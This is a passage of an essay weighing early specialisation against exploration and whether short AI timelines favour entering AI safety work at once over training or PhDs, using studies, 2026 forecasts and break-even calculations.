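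But the gap did not lead to a lasting difference in pay. Malamud (2010), in *Breadth vs. Depth*, used a survey of 1980 graduates and found that switchers earned about 7% less in their first year, but had caught up after six. Average pay and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two systems. This is unsurprising, because if later specialisation prevents six switches per hundred graduates, each costing 7% of first-year pay, it raises average first-year pay by only about 0.4%. Malamud suggested that the benefit of a better match may roughly cancel the loss of specific skills, or that the benefit may be in something other than wages. A wrong choice might matter far more in careers aimed at social impact, if problems differ in importance as much as 80,000 Hours believes.

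In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied the order in which people explore and focus. They followed 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and used software to group each person's works by style or topic. They then looked for hot streaks, which are runs of successful works close together, with success measured by auction prices, film ratings or citations.

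People worked on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. A shift from exploring to focusing was more likely to coincide with the real start of a streak than with a start the researchers placed at random. The increase was 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. Exploring without then focusing, or focusing without exploring first, coincided with the start of a streak less often than expected by chance.

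This looks much like 80,000 Hours' sequence, but most of the exploration took place within a profession. Jackson Pollock, for example, tried other styles of painting before his "drip period". The study also shows only an association, so people may have narrowed their work because something had started to succeed. However, the topic that scientists settled on was less likely to be the most popular or most cited of those they had explored, which supports Todd's worry about ranked lists.

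In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in fields including sport, science, music and chess. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of the adult internationals had not done so as juniors. The two groups were therefore nearly 90% different people. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes had. Nobel laureates had likewise worked and studied more widely than winners of national science awards. One explanation in the review is that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.

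Junior internationals had about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of competing internationally as adults, so early success is not a bad sign. But they were less than 1% of young athletes, and most adult internationals had not been junior internationals.

Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), raised a further problem with the comparison among elite adults. Early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, but looking only at the elite can reverse the relationship. Reaching the elite takes some combination of early ability, practice, luck and other advantages. Those who get there without one of these usually have more of the others, so early success can look like a handicap within the elite. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* used simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone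 can produce such reversals. Güllich and colleagues had rejected two other statistical explanations, partly because the relationship among elite adults was negative, but Nivard attributes that negative relationship to selection.

Their own review also shows a different pattern among adults who are good but not world-class. In this group, more practice in the main discipline goes with better performance, and practice in other disciplines makes a negligible difference.

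## Whether short AI timelines mean starting at once

Most people in those studies had decades to explore and then specialise. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years may not have that long. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forbes reported in August 2025 that some students were leaving Harvard and MIT because they feared AGI, in some cases to work on AI safety.

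### The case for starting at once

One argument for leaving early is that later work may come too late to help. Research on how to control AGI does little good once a company has built and released it. 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that people had a limited window to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the laws and norms around it.

The field is also more neglected now than it probably will be later, so each extra person matters more. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023) compared being one of 300 researchers with being one of 1,500. A commenter on Alex Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, and concluded that a year's work now could be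 worth 3 to 10 times a year's work a decade later. A field grows to 2.6 times its size after ten years at 10%, and to about 6.2 times at 20%, so the estimate roughly assumes that a person's value falls in proportion to the size of the field. Lawsen replied that most newcomers had been junior people who needed direction, which could make experienced researchers more valuable as the field grew.

People who wait for proof of short timelines may also find that it comes too late. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, acknowledged this even though he thought timelines should not have much influence on the decision to do a PhD. Someone who prepares for AGI to arrive soon can still change plans after learning that it is further off, but someone who prepares for a distant date cannot if the first sign of the mistake is AGI itself.

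Todd's career gives some support to early entry. In about 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers it was a good time to start working on AI, but Todd kept building the effective altruism community. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he almost wished he had followed the advice, since many who did are now senior in nonprofits, governments and safety teams. But they had about ten years to rise, while someone who joins now and expects AGI in 2029 has three.

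80,000 Hours thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, and in 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It kept its older material but planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. Some readers objected. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought the charity should not commit itself to a single cause when it attracts people through a general interest in doing good. Todd had once valued a breadth of causes because it kept the community's options open. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might fail, and still did not think everyone should work on AI.

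### How far current forecasts differ

Forecast AI timelines became shorter in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

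In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, again assuming no slowdown.

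Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration that produces AI more competent than any human expert) before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Earlier in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

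These forecasts are of different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but they differ enough to matter for a student. Someone who began a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, about when Patel expects AI to match every expert but ten years before Erdil's median for full automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concluded that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

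### The dispute over PhDs

A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, so it is one of the longest delays that people entering AI safety consider. A researcher who started a PhD in Germany and quit wrote *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. The researcher thinks most academic papers on AI safety have no practical effect, partly because academics are far from the companies building the most advanced models and often do not know which problems are urgent there. Academics also have less computing power and cannot examine the inside of unreleased models. The researcher adds that machine learning employers care more about good work than degrees, and that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside AI models, have no graduate degree.

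But the same writer accepts that a PhD can be the best choice for people who cannot get a job at a safety organisation, or who want the freedom to develop their own ideas. One reader replied that a PhD is the easiest way to get paid to do research, and that students can join fellowships and training programmes at the same time.

The main argument for more PhDs is that they train research leads, the people who decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often tell a student within a week that it is unpromising. Someone working alone gets no such help, and an engineer at a company mostly carries out other people's ideas. Advocates think a PhD takes about five years, and agree that it looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. They also do not recommend a PhD for most other roles in AI safety.

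Lawsen thought that personal fit would usually settle the question, and used forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to show why. In early 2023, these gave a 91% chance that AGI had not yet arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive only after January 2029. If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value. The delay is then worthwhile if it makes the person slightly more than twice as effective. Lawsen thought the delay would lose less than this, because PhD students do research while they train and the years they lose are their most junior ones.

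Doubling one's effectiveness is hard, though, and under today's shortest forecasts a PhD would have to do more than that. If the chance of AGI before a PhD ends is 80%, the degree has to make later work five times as valuable. Another commenter suggested a better way to combine the two considerations, in which shorter timelines raise the level of fit a person needs before a PhD is worth doing. A student with an excellent supervisor and a relevant project might still be a good enough fit, while someone who drifted into a PhD after enjoying a master's thesis probably would not be.

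### Sprinting or investing

Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, worried in 2023 that people were dropping everything to work on short timelines before they had the skills to contribute. He suggested imagining that AGI will certainly arrive in 2027, then in 2032, then in 2042, and writing a plan for each date. People then estimate how much good each plan would do, multiply by the probability they give to its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. Kidd also allowed for blending the plans, which is useful now that 2027 is next year.

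A first-year university student published a similar calculation in 2026. The student compared sprinting into technical AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations:

| Plan | Impact if timelines are short | Impact if timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If both timelines are equally likely, sprinting has an expected impact of 3.5 and investing 25. More generally, if *p* is the probability of short timelines, sprinting wins when

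5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 48/53, or about 91%.

The student said the numbers were made up. The result depends mostly on the value of 50 given to investing under medium timelines, which is 25 times the value of sprinting. If investing yields 10 instead, the threshold falls to about 62%.

The choice of 2 also matters, because it means that people who sprint and then turn out to have more time never catch up. But many universities let students take a leave of absence. Suppose a student who sprinted could return and eventually achieve 7, compared with 10 for someone who never left. Sprinting would then be the better choice whenever *p* was above 37.5%. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 fall on opposite sides of that figure. Before leaving, a student should therefore find out whether the university will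 take them back.

Some people also need less preparation than they think. One of Kidd's readers had seen a few newcomers make useful contributions within a year, though most already had a background in AI. Daniel Ziegler, who could already program, asked a leading researcher at OpenAI how to enter the field, spent six weeks studying with a housemate and got a job on OpenAI's safety team.

### How much a delay has to gain

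80,000 Hours tells Ziegler's story in the career capital chapter of its May 2026 guide, *How to get good at something useful*. The chapter warns against both failing to invest in oneself and waiting too long to have an impact.

80,000 Hours suggests that people torn between starting now and training first ask how many years they have in which their work can still affect the problem, and how much more career capital they would gain by training first. Even with five years left, it says, one year of training is worthwhile if it makes a person 30% more productive for the other four, because they would then do the equivalent of 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years of work at their current productivity instead of 5.

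The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a person trains for *d* years within a horizon of *H* years and then produces a fraction *g* more each year, training wins when

(*H* − *d*)(1 + *g*) > *H*, or *g* > *d*/(*H* − *d*).

If training takes one year in five, the break-even gain is 25%, so 80,000 Hours' example passes narrowly. But the rule treats every year's work as equally valuable. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the last, perhaps because the field is filling up, the five years are worth 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Training first then means giving up the most valuable year, which raises the break-even gain to about 42%, so the example fails.

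| Time horizon | Gain needed from 1 year of training | The same, if work loses 20% of its value each year | Gain needed from 4 years of training | The same, if work loses 20% of its value each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 69% | cannot win | cannot win |
| 5 years | 25% | 42% | 400% | 721% |
| 10 years | 11% | 29% | 67% | 195% |
| 20 years | 5% | 25% | 25% | 148% |

Four years of training is hard to justify with a five-year horizon, but a few weeks of study like Ziegler's is almost always worthwhile. The table's figures are for people who achieve nothing while they train. If a PhD student produces half as much as they would in a job, four years of training needs to raise their later output by 33%, instead of 67%, to break even over a ten-year horizon.

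Work could also become more valuable as AGI approaches. 80,000 Hours expects the most important moments to come when people deploy truly advanced systems or sign key treaties, so it advises getting into a good position beforehand. If each year's work is worth 20% more than the last, the break-even gain for spending the first of five years preparing falls to about 16%. 80,000 Hours thinks the way the value of work changes over time depends on the job. Movement builders have more reason to hurry, because their recruits go on to recruit others, while for alignment research the total done before AGI matters most.

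Nobody knows their horizon, so 80,000 Hours suggests considering several scenarios and taking an average. This works for short delays but can mislead for long ones. If horizons of 3 and 20 years are equally likely, the average is 11.5 years, and the rule requires a gain of 53% from four years of training. The true figure is 44%, because in the short scenario the person loses only three years, not four.

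### Aiming later than the shortest forecasts

In his 2026 interview, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop working well or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, potentially for decades.

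Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would matter more. Todd replied that a new student can do little about AGI in 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concluded that many younger people should plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later than the shortest forecasts, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can focus on the fastest scenario.

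Whether it is better to wait depends on whether people's ability to help grows faster than the value of that help declines. Becoming ten times as effective over ten years means improving by about 26% a year. If the value of the same help falls by 20% a year, the two almost cancel, and even a small chance that AGI arrives first makes waiting the worse choice. If the person instead becomes 100 times as effective, a year's work at the end of the decade is worth nearly 11 times a year's work now, or about 5 times after allowing for a 50% chance of being too late. Todd's argument is therefore strong for people on the path to a very influential position but weak for those who would improve at an ordinary rate.

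Ord made a similar argument for projects such as writing a book, founding a research field or completing a PhD. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and gave a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the risk of being late lowers its expected value by only a fifth. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the loss would be more than half. Ord accepted that direct work is also favoured because AI safety is neglected today, and that this is sometimes the stronger reason. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after they consider AI timelines.

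### When AI devalues a specialism

Another risk of long training is that AI may learn to do the work before the training ends. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70% of the 268 respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI progress had reduced their motivation for research. They answered before an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

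The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried mathematicians may have been more likely to answer. It also measures what people expect to do, and many may end up staying. But the respondents spent years building one of the narrowest kinds of career capital, and many now doubt they will use it in the career they trained for.

Specialists in technical AI safety face the same risk. Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics because so much of it consists of well-defined problems whose results a computer can check. If that is right, the skills that let someone start in AI safety quickly, such as programming and running standard experiments, may be among the first to lose their value. That is a reason to use them soon and not to spend four years acquiring them. Ord has found very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields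 of mathematics, so the judgement that research leads spend years developing may keep its value longer.
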